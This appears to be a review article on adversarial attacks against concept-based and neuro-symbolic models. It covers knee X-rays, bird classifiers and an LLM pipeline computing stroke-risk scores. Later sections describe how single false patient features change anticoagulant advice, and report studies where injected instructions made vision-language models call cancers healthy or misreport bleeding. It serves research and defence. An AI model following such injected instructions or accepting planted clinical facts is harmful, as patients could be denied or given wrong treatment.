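The attack can also cause a doctor's accurate correction to make the grade wrong. In the example above, the extractor reports 1 for the spurs and 3 for the narrowing. Both values are false, but they cancel out, so the average of 2 is the correct grade. A radiologist then sees the large spurs on the X-ray and corrects the 1 to a 3. The model now averages 3 and 3 and raises the grade to 3, which is wrong because the value for the narrowing is still false.

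The same problem arises when a second rule uses the concepts. If the hospital refers every patient with a narrowing of 3 to a surgeon, the false 3 triggers a referral even though the grade is correct. A monitor that compares the grade with a second model's grade would find no difference. In a larger symbolic engine with many rules, keeping one conclusion fixed does not prevent the others from changing.

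### Robust Concept Learning

Sinha and colleagues also proposed a defence, Robust Concept Learning. It is a form of adversarial training, which means that the network trains on attacked images, and it applies this idea to the concepts. The procedure repeats a short cycle:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct concepts and classes.
2. Search within the budget for changes to the images that disturb the predicted concepts.
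3. Adjust the weights so that the network gives the right concepts despite these changes, while it continues to learn the class.
4. Attack the updated network with the next batch.

The search has to start afresh each time because a change that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

The two-pixel detector for red lights from the first section shows what such training can achieve. Its score was 14x₁ − 10x₂ − 2.2. For the image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the score was 2.2, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 lowered it to −0.2, so the detector no longer reported a red light. Suppose training changes the score to 7x₁ − 5x₂. The same image still scores 2.2, but the same attack lowers the score only to 1.0. This corresponds to a probability of 0.73, so the detector still outputs the symbol for a red light.

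The smaller weights can cause errors on other images. For an image without a red light, with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, the old detector gives a score of −1.6 and correctly detects no light. The new one gives 0.3 and falsely detects a light, even though the image has not been attacked. A real network has far more freedom to avoid such errors, but adversarial training often reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

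With the defence, the erasure attack removed 18% of the targeted concepts on the digits, 23% on the birds and 1% on the knees. Against the undefended joint models, it removed 67%, 66% and 62%.

### How severe the test of the defence was

Sinha and colleagues tested the defended models with their own attacks and varied only the budget. On the digits, the success rate was 18% at a budget of 10 and 22% at a budget of 30. They did not run an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. The results therefore show that the defence works against the attacks in the study, but not how well it would work against a new one.

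The 1% figure for knees depends on how large a change counts as a flip, because knee concepts are grades. Sinha and colleagues used a threshold of 2. *Coherence Learning using Keypoint-based Pooling Network for Accurately Assessing Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis* (2021) explains that the standard grading system has four possible grades for each sign in each part of the joint. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* (2019) counts bone spurs and narrowing as present from grade 1. On that scale, 2 is a demanding threshold. But Koh and colleagues rescaled the grades so that one unit equals one standard deviation, and if Sinha and colleagues kept this step, the threshold is two standard deviations.

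The success rate can understate the damage, because on either scale a score could fall from 2.9 to 2.1 without counting as a flip, and a doctor might care about the difference. But this does not seem to explain the 1% success rate. The undefended models had rates of 62% and 54% on the same knees, and the mean shift in the knee scores was only 0.0019. If many scores had stopped just short of the threshold, the mean shift would probably be larger, unless upward and downward shifts cancelled out.

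A more serious reason for doubt is that the success rate stayed at 1% when the budget rose from 10 to 15 and then to 20. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace one X-ray with another and obtain any concepts the extractor can produce, so the success rate of a good attack must rise eventually. The flat rate may mean that the model is robust up to 20, or that training has made the gradients around each image useless to the attacker while harmful changes still exist nearby.

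Two further attacks would help decide between these explanations. One would search for harmful changes without using gradients, and the other would create altered X-rays on an undefended model and try them on the defended one. If either removed many more concepts than the original attack, the 1% would reflect a weak attack. Until someone runs such tests, the 18% and 23% on the other two datasets are more believable than the 1%, because the attack still works there to some degree.

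### Adversarial training against an unfamiliar attack

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) revisited the three attacks in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* and used the confounding version in their experiments. They trained bottleneck models against one kind of perturbation, then tested them on that kind and on one not used in training. Their adversarial training may differ in detail from Robust Concept Learning but relies on the same principle.

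They measured how well the predicted concepts obey a set of rules about birds, with a maximum score of 100. They also tested their own system, AGAIN, which uses these rules to repair the concepts.

| Model | Perturbation | No attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | unfamiliar | 96.3 | 89.3 | 77.4 | 53.1 | 39.4 |
| Adversarially trained | familiar | 93.4 | 92.9 | 85.6 | 75.6 | 59.6 |
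| Adversarially trained | unfamiliar | 93.4 | 87.6 | 77.5 | 53.3 | 39.7 |
| AGAIN | unfamiliar | 96.3 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 93.8 | 92.1 |

Training helped against the familiar perturbation at every budget. The trained model did no better than an undefended model against the unfamiliar perturbation, and it scored about three points lower on unaltered photographs. On hospital records from 17,289 patients, the trained model scored 60.9 against the familiar perturbation and 40.8 against the unfamiliar one, at a budget of 32. This is the strongest evidence so far that the success of Robust Concept Learning may depend on facing the kind of attack used in training.

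AGAIN checks the concepts after they are predicted and does not change the training. It has 15,063 rules for the birds, about three quarters of which link a species to an attribute that it must have or cannot have. The rest link two attributes that occur together or exclude each other. Each rule has a weight, because some exceptions are normal even without an attack. When the predicted concepts fit the rules too poorly, AGAIN tries changes to the concepts involved, keeps those that most improve the fit, and passes the corrected list to the class predictor. At the largest budget, it detected 98.3% of the images with the unfamiliar perturbation.

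The score of 92.1 overstates AGAIN's performance, since the system changes the concepts to make them obey the rules. A fairer test is to compare the concepts with the correct labels. At a budget of 32, AGAIN got 93.9% of concepts right, while the adversarially trained bottleneck model got 80.4%. The repair therefore restores many true concepts as well as making the list consistent.

It can do this because it assumes that the predicted species is correct, and the attack leaves that prediction unchanged. An attacker who knows about AGAIN would no longer keep the species fixed. If the attacked model labels a crow as a gull, the rules for gulls apply, and AGAIN may replace correct crow attributes with false ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong class leads to wrong corrections, but they did not test such an attack. Even without an attack, their model predicted the right species for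 only 62.5% of the birds, so the repair often starts from the wrong species. Similar species share many attributes, which probably limits the damage.

### Changing the class through the concepts

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, reverses the aim of the erasure attack. The attacker wants a different class and looks for the smallest change in the concepts that produces it. When the second stage of the model is linear, a formula gives this change directly. Let w_y and w_t be the weights for the current class y and the target class t, and let β be the lead of y over t. The smallest change that brings the two classes level is

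δ = β · (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. For example, suppose "crow" leads "raven" by 1.0, and the weights for "raven" are higher by 3 on one attribute and by 1 on another. The attacker then has to raise the first attribute by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, because 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.0. Any further increase makes "raven" the winner. The attacker changes the first attribute more because each unit of change there has more effect on the class.

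Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, rewards the model during training for making this smallest change larger. Sridhar tested it on 15 bird species with all 312 attributes. The abstract reports that the size of the required change rose from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the original, but these two results come from different settings:

| Strength of the defence | Accuracy | Relative size of the required change |
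|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | about 4,250 |

With a loss of two percentage points, the required change rises to 14.3. The setting that reaches 4,250 loses more than ten points.

The larger number, 4,250, also cannot be a distance between two valid lists of concepts. Each of the 312 values lies between 0 and 1, so two lists can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. The model assigns different species to different photographs, so an attacker can always change the class by using some valid list within that distance.

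Sridhar also argues that a larger change in the concepts requires a larger change in the pixels. On this argument, the pixel change must be at least the concept change divided by L, the greatest rate at which the concepts can change as the pixels change. Without a value for L, this guarantees very little, because small changes to the pixels can shift a deep network's concepts a great deal. Sridhar shows two albatross photographs on which attacking the pixels directly changed the undefended model's answer but not SPECTRA's. Two examples are too few to give a success rate comparable with the 23% for Robust Concept Learning on birds.

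## Whether a concept layer protects the final answer

Most of the attacks in the previous section left the predicted class unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether predicting the class from named concepts makes it easier or harder to change. Some report that concept bottleneck models keep more of their accuracy under attack than ordinary networks. Others, including Sinha and colleagues, treat the concepts as another point of attack.

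### The filtering argument

*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) argues that concepts filter out variation in the image that is irrelevant to the answer. If an ordinary network has learned that gulls usually appear over water, an attacker can make it misclassify a gull by altering the background. The background should matter less to a bottleneck model whose concepts describe only the bird.

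Rasheed and colleagues measure vulnerability by the size of the gradient of the answer with respect to the image. For an extractor g and a class predictor f, the chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = ∇ₓ g(x) · ∇_c f(c)

The gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels is the product of how fast the concepts change with the pixels and how fast the score changes with the concepts. This formula does not support their conclusion that the product is smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network. If a concept rises by 5 per unit of pixel change, the class score rises by 1 when the concept's weight is 0.2 and by 10 when the weight is 2. An ordinary network with a gradient of 4 would be more vulnerable than the first model and less vulnerable than the second. The formula also applies to the ordinary network in their experiments, which consists of the same two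 parts trained without concept labels.

They also try to measure how much irrelevant information the concepts remove. Their measure is the uncertainty about the answer given both the image and the concepts, minus the uncertainty given the image alone. This difference is always zero, because the extractor computes the concepts from the image and so they add no information to it.

The bird labels weaken the argument further because they are the same for every training photograph of a species. Anything that helps identify the species therefore also helps predict the attributes. An extractor can learn to report a gull's attributes when it detects water, so the background can still affect the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether concept layers filter out such cues.

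### Accuracy under attack

Rasheed and colleagues compared sequentially trained, jointly trained and ordinary networks on handwritten digits and the bird photographs. They attacked each model using projected gradient descent with full knowledge of the model. On the digits, once the attack budget exceeded 0.1, the sequential model was 2.15 percentage points more accurate than the joint model and 3.67 points more accurate than the ordinary network.

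On the bird images, the ordinary network was the most accurate without an attack and remained ahead at attack budgets from 0.0005 to 0.001. The sequential model did better at larger budgets. At 0.005, it led the joint model by 9.03 points and the ordinary network by 10.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is only slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps.

The joint model was less than two points ahead of the ordinary network on both datasets. Both bottleneck models had a concept layer, so most of the advantage came from sequential training. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that joint training lets fragile image features pass through the concepts because the extractor also learns to predict the class.

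Adversarial training reversed the result on the birds. The ordinary network became about 9 points more accurate than the bottleneck models and was also more robust to attack budgets not used in training. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it can learn any useful feature, whereas a bottleneck model has to work through a fixed list of concepts. An operator who expects attacks would probably use adversarial training, so this comparison matters more in practice than the one between undefended models.

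They also tested the adversarially trained models with two other attacks. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and DeepFool moves the image step by step towards the nearest boundary between classes. The ordinary network did best against both attacks on the birds, while the results on the digits were mixed. Adding concepts did not steadily improve the digit models either. The joint model's accuracy under attack stayed close to the ordinary network's with up to three added concepts, jumped above the sequential model's with four, and then fluctuated.

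### A similar claim that stronger attacks weakened

The evidence that undefended bottleneck models have an advantage comes only from tests with projected gradient descent. Related research on information bottleneck models shows why those tests may not be enough. An information bottleneck model learns an internal representation that keeps as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the answer. It has no named concepts, but the filtering argument applies to it even more directly. Earlier studies had reported that such models could withstand attacks better than adversarially trained networks.

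Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, repeated the tests with stronger attacks. On handwritten digits, they first used the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.5. This budget is large enough to turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should beat the 10% accuracy of guessing. The models scored higher, so the attack was missing harmful changes. With projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.2, accuracy fell to zero as the number of random restarts increased.

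On small colour photographs, some undefended ordinary networks were more accurate under a standard version of projected gradient descent than an adversarially trained network, whose reported accuracy was 45.8%. A stronger set of attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. The same attacks left the best information bottleneck model with 15.8% accuracy, so it may have some robustness, but far less than the earlier tests suggested.

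Korshunova and colleagues also built a problem in which the ideal filter is easy to describe. One feature always predicts the right answer and usually takes a large change to reverse. A second feature is right 90% of the time but never exceeds 1 in size. The ideal model would ignore the second, but the trained model used it, and shifting it by 1 caused errors.

Concept bottleneck models could hinder a gradient attack in a similar way. When a concept's probability is close to 0 or 1, the logistic function is almost flat, so the gradient contains little information about how to flip that concept. The 10.7-point advantage may therefore be an artefact, and only stronger attacks on the same models could rule that out.

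### Changing the class without changing any listed concept

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) describes an attack that reverses the aim of the erasure attack by changing the class while leaving every concept on the same side of its threshold. Suppose a model predicts "crow" when the probabilities of three attributes add up to more than 2.4. An unaltered photograph gives 0.9 for each, or 2.7 in total. The attacker lowers each to 0.7, so the total is 2.1 and the model no longer predicts "crow". If the threshold is 0.5, all three attributes are still above it, so the user sees the same list of attributes as before.

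The attack uses projected gradient descent to change the class and checks the concepts after each step. If a concept is about to flip, the attack finds the pixels whose changes push it towards the threshold and cancels or partly reverses those changes. Opsahl and Antun tested it on the birds and on synthetic images of coloured shapes. They counted a success only if the class changed and no concept did:

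| Data | Their attack | Ordinary projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| Shapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| Shapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The bird result comes from models that had learned the concepts poorly. They got at least 15 concepts wrong on about half of the test images, while the 3% error that Koh and colleagues reported corresponds to an average of three or four per image. The shape models had learned their concepts properly, and the attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of the images.

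A hard bottleneck rules out this attack, because the same yes-or-no concept values always give the same class. To change the class, the attacker has to flip at least one concept, which leaves a visible error in the list. However, a hard bottleneck also turns a small change near a threshold into a fully certain fact, which is the weakness described earlier.

Concept labels protect against one kind of tampering. Some networks explain an answer by comparing the image with learned prototypes, and *Birds look like cars* (2025) finds that an attacker can manipulate these prototypes. The same manipulation does not work on concept bottleneck models, because training ties each concept to a human label. The labels protect the meaning of the concepts, but an attacker can still alter the image.

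### Testing both models on generated images

*Interpretable but Fragile?*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, tests both kinds of model on the same generated images to try to explain the conflicting results. An image generator turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. The researchers inserted a layer of named concepts into the generator, 15 for birds and 18 for a simpler dataset with ten classes, such as cars and dogs. They could then change an image in two ways. A latent change shifts the code slightly and alters the picture continuously. A concept flip switches an attribute on or off before the generator draws the picture.

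The ordinary classifier and the concept model shared the same pretrained network. The concept model was post-hoc, meaning the researchers added the concept layer after the network was trained. They kept only images that both models classified the same way and used the shared answer as the reference.

Zhang and colleagues used three measures:

- The concept flip rate is the average number of the generator's concepts that change.
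- The prediction flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes.
- Decision function sensitivity is the average distance that the concept model's own list of concept scores moves.

On the birds, the concept model changed its answer slightly more often at every strength they tested. The p-values in the table test whether the two models differ and include a correction explained below:

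| Random change to the image | Ordinary network | Concept model | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Latent, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent, size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

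All nine comparisons in the full results had p-values below the usual limit of 0.05 before correction. But with nine tests, the chance that at least one falls below the limit by luck is higher than 5%. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. After this correction, only the difference at five flipped concepts remained significant. Even this result may overstate the evidence, because Zhang and colleagues calculated it from five random subsets that could share images. The difference is also small in practice, since both models changed their answer on nearly four out of five images.

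The number of flipped concepts did not fully predict how often the class changed. Latent changes of size 0.5 flipped 3.15 concepts on average and changed the concept model's answer on 87.8% of images, a larger share than flipping five concepts directly did. Decision function sensitivity tracked class changes more closely than the number of flipped concepts did.

A concept flip in this study differs from a false symbol because the generator redraws the bird with the new attribute, so an extractor that reports that attribute may be right. After five flips, the picture may no longer show the original species, so a classifier that changes its answer may also be right. The prediction flip rate therefore measures both errors and sensitivity to real changes in the picture.

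### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Random changes rarely include the worst one, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated guarantees with randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and outputs the most common class. If that class is much more common than any other, a small shift of the input cannot change the output, because the noisy copies before and after the shift largely overlap.

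For latent changes, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed answer stays the same for every shift up to the radius

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the positions are 1.28 and −1.64, so the radius is 0.05 × 2.92, or about 0.146. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a radius of only 0.039. Zhang and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 1,000 noisy copies and used cautious bounds, so each guarantee holds with at least 95% confidence.

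On the bird dataset, with σ = 0.1, the average radius was 0.103 for the ordinary network and 0.092 for the concept model. The smoothed ordinary network gave the reference answer on 81.7% of images, and the smoothed concept model on 77.2%. On the simpler dataset, both models had a radius of 0.246. The cautious bounds limit the radius to about 0.25 even if all 1,000 copies agree, so this test could not show a difference between the models.

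For concept flips, the noise flips each of the generator's concepts with probability ρ. The guarantee is a number of flips that the attacker can make without changing the smoothed answer. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the attacker flips one concept. That concept had its original value in 90% of the noisy copies before the attack, but has it in only 10% afterwards. If the winning class had a probability p of at least 0.9, its probability after the attack is at least

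0.1 + 9 · (p − 0.9)

A class with a probability of 0.96 keeps at least 0.64 and still wins. A class with 0.92 might fall to 0.28, so the method gives no guarantee in that case.

The bird images almost never met this condition. The average guarantee was below 0.01 flips for both models, so hardly any image was guaranteed protection against even one flip. This is unsurprising, because a single random flip had already changed the answer on more than 40% of images. On the simpler dataset, both models had guarantees of about 1.8 flips at ρ = 0.1 and 3 flips at ρ = 0.2.

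These guarantees cover only changes to the generator's latent code or concepts. They do not apply to images that the generator would never produce, which an attacker can create by editing pixels.

### Different results for latent and concept attacks

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the random changes with an automated gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. It searched for harmful changes either in the latent code or in the generator's concepts. The table shows how often each model still gave the reference answer on bird images:

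| Target of the attack | Budget | Ordinary network | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The concept model resisted the latent attack better but the concept attack worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept layer can reduce the effect of continuous changes but also gives an attacker a new place to attack. This conclusion would reconcile the filtering argument with the warnings about an exposed layer.

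The evidence for this explanation is limited. The 3-point gap at the larger concept budget would be only six images if the test set had 200, the size of the subsets in Zhang and colleagues' other experiments. The advantage against latent attacks is larger, but it conflicts with the other latent tests, in which the concept model changed its answer more often and had smaller guaranteed radii. The concept layer may remove the most harmful directions without helping against random ones, or it may make the gradients less useful to the attacker, as in the information bottleneck models. Zhang and colleagues present the attack as a stress test, not a direct comparison of the two models.

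Smoothing improved accuracy under attack in all eight comparisons. The concept model's accuracy against the stronger latent attack, for example, rose from 23.5% to 33.5%. Without an attack, however, smoothing over concepts reduced accuracy from 100% to 88.5% for the ordinary network and to 82.5% for the concept model.

Zhang and colleagues also added classes to the simpler dataset to see whether the task affects the comparison. With ten more classes that resembled the original ones, latent changes of size 0.5 altered the ordinary network's answer on 9.9% of images and the concept model's on 7.4%. The researchers suggest that concept layers are especially useful when classes are similar. But the benefit also depends on the underlying network. When they repeated the test with a different one, the changes altered the ordinary network's answer on 9.1% of images and the concept model's on 12.2%.

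Rasheed and colleagues attacked pixels and found the largest benefit in sequentially trained models. Zhang and colleagues did not directly test this result, because they did not attack pixels and used only post-hoc concept models.

### The distance reported for SPECTRA

SPECTRA, the training defence from the previous section, has a reported distance of about 4,250 to the nearest harmful concept change, far greater than the largest possible distance between two valid lists of concepts. A model that really resisted every change within the valid range would give the same answer for every photograph. With 15 species in equal numbers, that model would be right about 7% of the time, while SPECTRA is right 61.6% of the time.

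The published results also include a score called attackability, and the reported distance is one divided by this score. An attackability of 2.196 corresponds to a distance of 0.46, 0.507 to 1.97, and 0.070 to 14.3. The distance of 4,250 corresponds to an attackability of about 0.0002, which is rounded to zero in the results. The distance grows without limit as the score approaches zero. At a stronger setting, the distance reaches 49 million while accuracy drops to 54.9%.

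The two albatross photographs mentioned earlier are the only direct evidence about altered pixels, and one of those tests used noise instead of a gradient attack. A more useful measure for yes-or-no concepts would be how many concepts must flip before the class changes. The robust form of neural probabilistic circuits, discussed later, is based on this idea.

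## False patient features in clinical decision rules

Many treatment decisions in medicine depend on published scores that add up points for facts about the patient, so one can often count by hand how many false symbols it takes to change an answer. One widely used score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Doctors usually advise patients with a high score to take an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents strokes by preventing blood clots but can cause bleeding.

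The facts needed for the score are scattered across letters and reports. A neural concept extractor can pull them out, and a very simple symbolic engine, a few lines of code, can then add up the points.

### A language model that fills in the score

*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at a German heart centre. A language model reads a patient's records and answers a separate query for each item of the risk score. It returns the values in a fixed format, and a Python program applies the scoring rules.

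The researchers tested six language models on the past records of 179 patients with atrial fibrillation and 76 with a severely narrowed heart valve. Two cardiologists independently determined the correct values, and a third settled disagreements. Across three scores, the pipeline's average agreement with the cardiologists was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.32 when language models calculated the scores themselves, and 0.31 for the scores the treating doctors had recorded.

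*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* also supports leaving the calculation to fixed code. In that 2026 benchmark, 11 language models extracted risk factors almost perfectly from 30 invented cases, but even the best agreed only moderately with cardiologists on the final risk category. The approach predates these models. In 2019, *Semantic computational analysis of anticoagulation use in atrial fibrillation* described a text-processing program that computed CHA₂DS₂-VASc from the discharge summaries of 10,030 patients.

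The Berlin pipeline extracted 97.4% of the CHA₂DS₂-VASc items correctly. If errors on the seven items were independent, about 17% of patients would have at least one wrong item even without an attack. Some errors come from misapplying a score's definitions. HAS-BLED, a score for bleeding risk, counts hypertension only if systolic blood pressure is above 160 mmHg, but language models working alone often counted it in patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. The pipeline's prompts include the exact definitions.

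The prompts also include an instruction to infer diabetes from the latest HbA1c value, a measure of long-term blood sugar, even if the letter does not mention the disease. This helps when a doctor forgets to record the diagnosis, but it also lets an attacker make the model falsely infer diabetes by changing one laboratory value.

### One patient and one false symbol at a time

*Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Arnold, 2025) summarises the 2023 US guideline. The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex, and two points each for a previous stroke and age 75 or over. The guideline recommends an anticoagulant from a score of 2 for men and 3 for women, and considers treatment reasonable at a lower score. The quality measures published in August 2026 are still based on this guideline (American Heart Association,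 *Top Things to Know*, 2026).

A 68-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and hypertension scores 2, one point for his age and one for hypertension. In this example, the engine recommends an anticoagulant at the US threshold unless the patient has a contraindication, a condition that makes the drug too dangerous. The table shows what happens if the extractor makes a single error.

| Error | Score | Threshold | Advice on an anticoagulant |
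|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | recommended |
| Hypertension erased | 1 | 2 | reasonable |
| Age read as 58 | 1 | 2 | reasonable |
| Age read as 78 | 3 | 2 | recommended |
| Diabetes inserted | 3 | 2 | recommended |
| Prior stroke inserted | 4 | 2 | recommended |
| Sex read as female | 3 | 3 | recommended |
| Contraindication inserted | 2 | 2 | blocked |

Erasing hypertension weakens the advice but does not rule out treatment. A program that only checks whether the score is at least 2 would miss this distinction and report that the man has no indication for the drug. Roeschl and colleagues evaluated their pipeline with this two-way split.

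The false stroke doubles the score without changing the advice, because the man was already at the threshold. It can still affect other rules, such as HAS-BLED, which also adds a point for stroke. If the man takes aspirin, that point raises his bleeding score from 2 to 3, which counts as high risk. According to Arnold, the US guideline describes bleeding scores as having no benefit, but a hospital that uses one might be more hesitant to treat him because of the false stroke, even though a stroke should make treatment more urgent.

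If the engine uses the same value for sex in both the score and the threshold, misreading a man's sex as female raises both by one, so the effects cancel for every patient. If it applies a threshold of 2 to everyone, the error produces a treatment recommendation for a man whose correct score is 1. The European rule avoids the problem by leaving sex out. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, lists that rule's thresholds as 2 for recommending treatment and 1 for considering it.

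Leaving out the point for sex, let s be the sum of the other points. Both guidelines then recommend treatment when s is at least 2, and the effect of a single false symbol follows directly:

- Inserting a one-point feature creates a recommendation only if s is 1.
- Inserting a prior stroke creates one if s is 0 or 1.
- Erasing a one-point feature removes a recommendation only if s is 2.
- Erasing a prior stroke removes one if s is 2 or 3.

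Reading an age of 75 or over as under 65 also lowers the score by two points. No error in a single item lowers it by more, so a patient whose score s is 4 or higher keeps the recommendation after any one error. These patients have the highest risk of stroke and are also the hardest to deprive of treatment by attacking the score.

A false contraindication can block a recommendation for anticoagulants at any score because the rule treats it as an exception. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2023), the guideline gives a moderate recommendation for a device that closes off the left atrial appendage, a pouch in the heart, in patients who cannot take anticoagulants long term. One false symbol could therefore replace a drug with an unnecessary implant. If an attack erases a true contraindication, a rule that treats missing symbols as false would recommend the drug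 to a patient who might bleed.

### False statements in clinical notes

An attacker who wants an extractor to report a false stroke from an image has to mislead it about what the image shows. In a discharge letter, the attacker can just write "history of stroke", and an accurate extractor will report it. The symbol matches the letter but is false of the patient, so improving the extractor's reading accuracy does not help. The extractor would have to assess whether the letter is true, and several studies have tested whether language models do this.

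In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, clinical sign or disease, and gave them to six language models. In 50% to 82% of outputs, depending on the model and the prompt, the model elaborated on the fabricated detail instead of questioning it. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, but making the output less random had no significant effect.

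*New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found that GPT-5 adopted the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A single warning prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, whereas a warning in the first study had reduced GPT-4o's rate only to 23%. The newer model was apparently better at rejecting false details, but only when warned. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may not apply to systems built today.

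These tests measure more than scoring errors. The pipeline's output format has no field for a fabricated disease that is not an item of CHA₂DS₂-VASc, so the scoring program never receives it, even if the language model writes about it at length. The fixed list of items keeps out irrelevant inventions, but it does not protect against an attacker who fabricates a condition that is on the list.

A larger study used real discharge notes, the type of document the Berlin pipeline reads. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each note, according to the trade-press summary *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*. The prompt asked 20 language models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. They still accepted the false content in almost 47% of cases, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).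 The rate was 9% for false health claims from Reddit.

The two sets contained different claims, so the gap does not show how much of the effect comes from the formal style of a hospital note. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. A small model that a hospital runs on its own computers to keep patient data private may therefore be more likely to accept false statements in the text.

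An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in the text so that the model follows it instead of the user's. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* tested three commercial models in simulated conversations with patients. The injections succeeded in 102 of 108 trials, and in 15 of 18 conversations about pregnancy. Some injections supported the harmful advice with invented guidelines or research. In the stroke pipeline, a hidden instruction might tell the model to report "no hypertension" although the letter clearly mentions hypertension. Unlike a false diagnosis, the resulting symbol would contradict the letter, so someone who compared the two could find the error.

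### Findings erased from and inserted into medical images

Finlayson and colleagues warned about adversarial attacks on medical machine learning in *Science* in 2019, when the concern was mainly small pixel changes that mislead image classifiers. The knee X-ray experiment described earlier shows that such changes can also erase individual clinical signs. Vision-language models are also open to a simpler attack, because they read any text in an image and may follow it as an instruction.

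Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested a hidden instruction on 18 images of confirmed cancers, three from each of six image types, including CT scans, ultrasound and tissue slides. The instruction told the model to name the organ but describe it as healthy. The researchers placed it in the text prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown beforehand, and varied how visible the text in the images was. They carried out 594 attacks in total.

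| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues report a 67% attack success rate for GPT-4o, which is the difference between its miss rates with and without the attack. This understates the effect on lesions the model could otherwise find. GPT-4o found 78% of lesions without an attack and 11% with one, so the attack removed about 86% of its correct findings.

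Against GPT-4o and Reka Core, instructions in faint or tiny text worked about as well as those in large, high-contrast text. Faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models. The researchers also tested three defences: a prompt that demanded ethical behaviour, a second copy of the model that checked the first answer for signs of manipulation, and both together. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical prompt reduced successful attacks on it from 64.8% to 27.8%. A second copy of a model is a poor independent check because it shares the first copy's weaknesses.

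This experiment tested only erasure because every image contained a cancer. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested both erasure and the insertion of false findings on surgical videos. They showed four models ten clips with bleeding and ten without, then added a text overlay that claimed the opposite. The table gives the share of clips each model classified correctly.

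| Model | Bleeding: no attack | Bleeding: attack | No bleeding: no attack | No bleeding: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |

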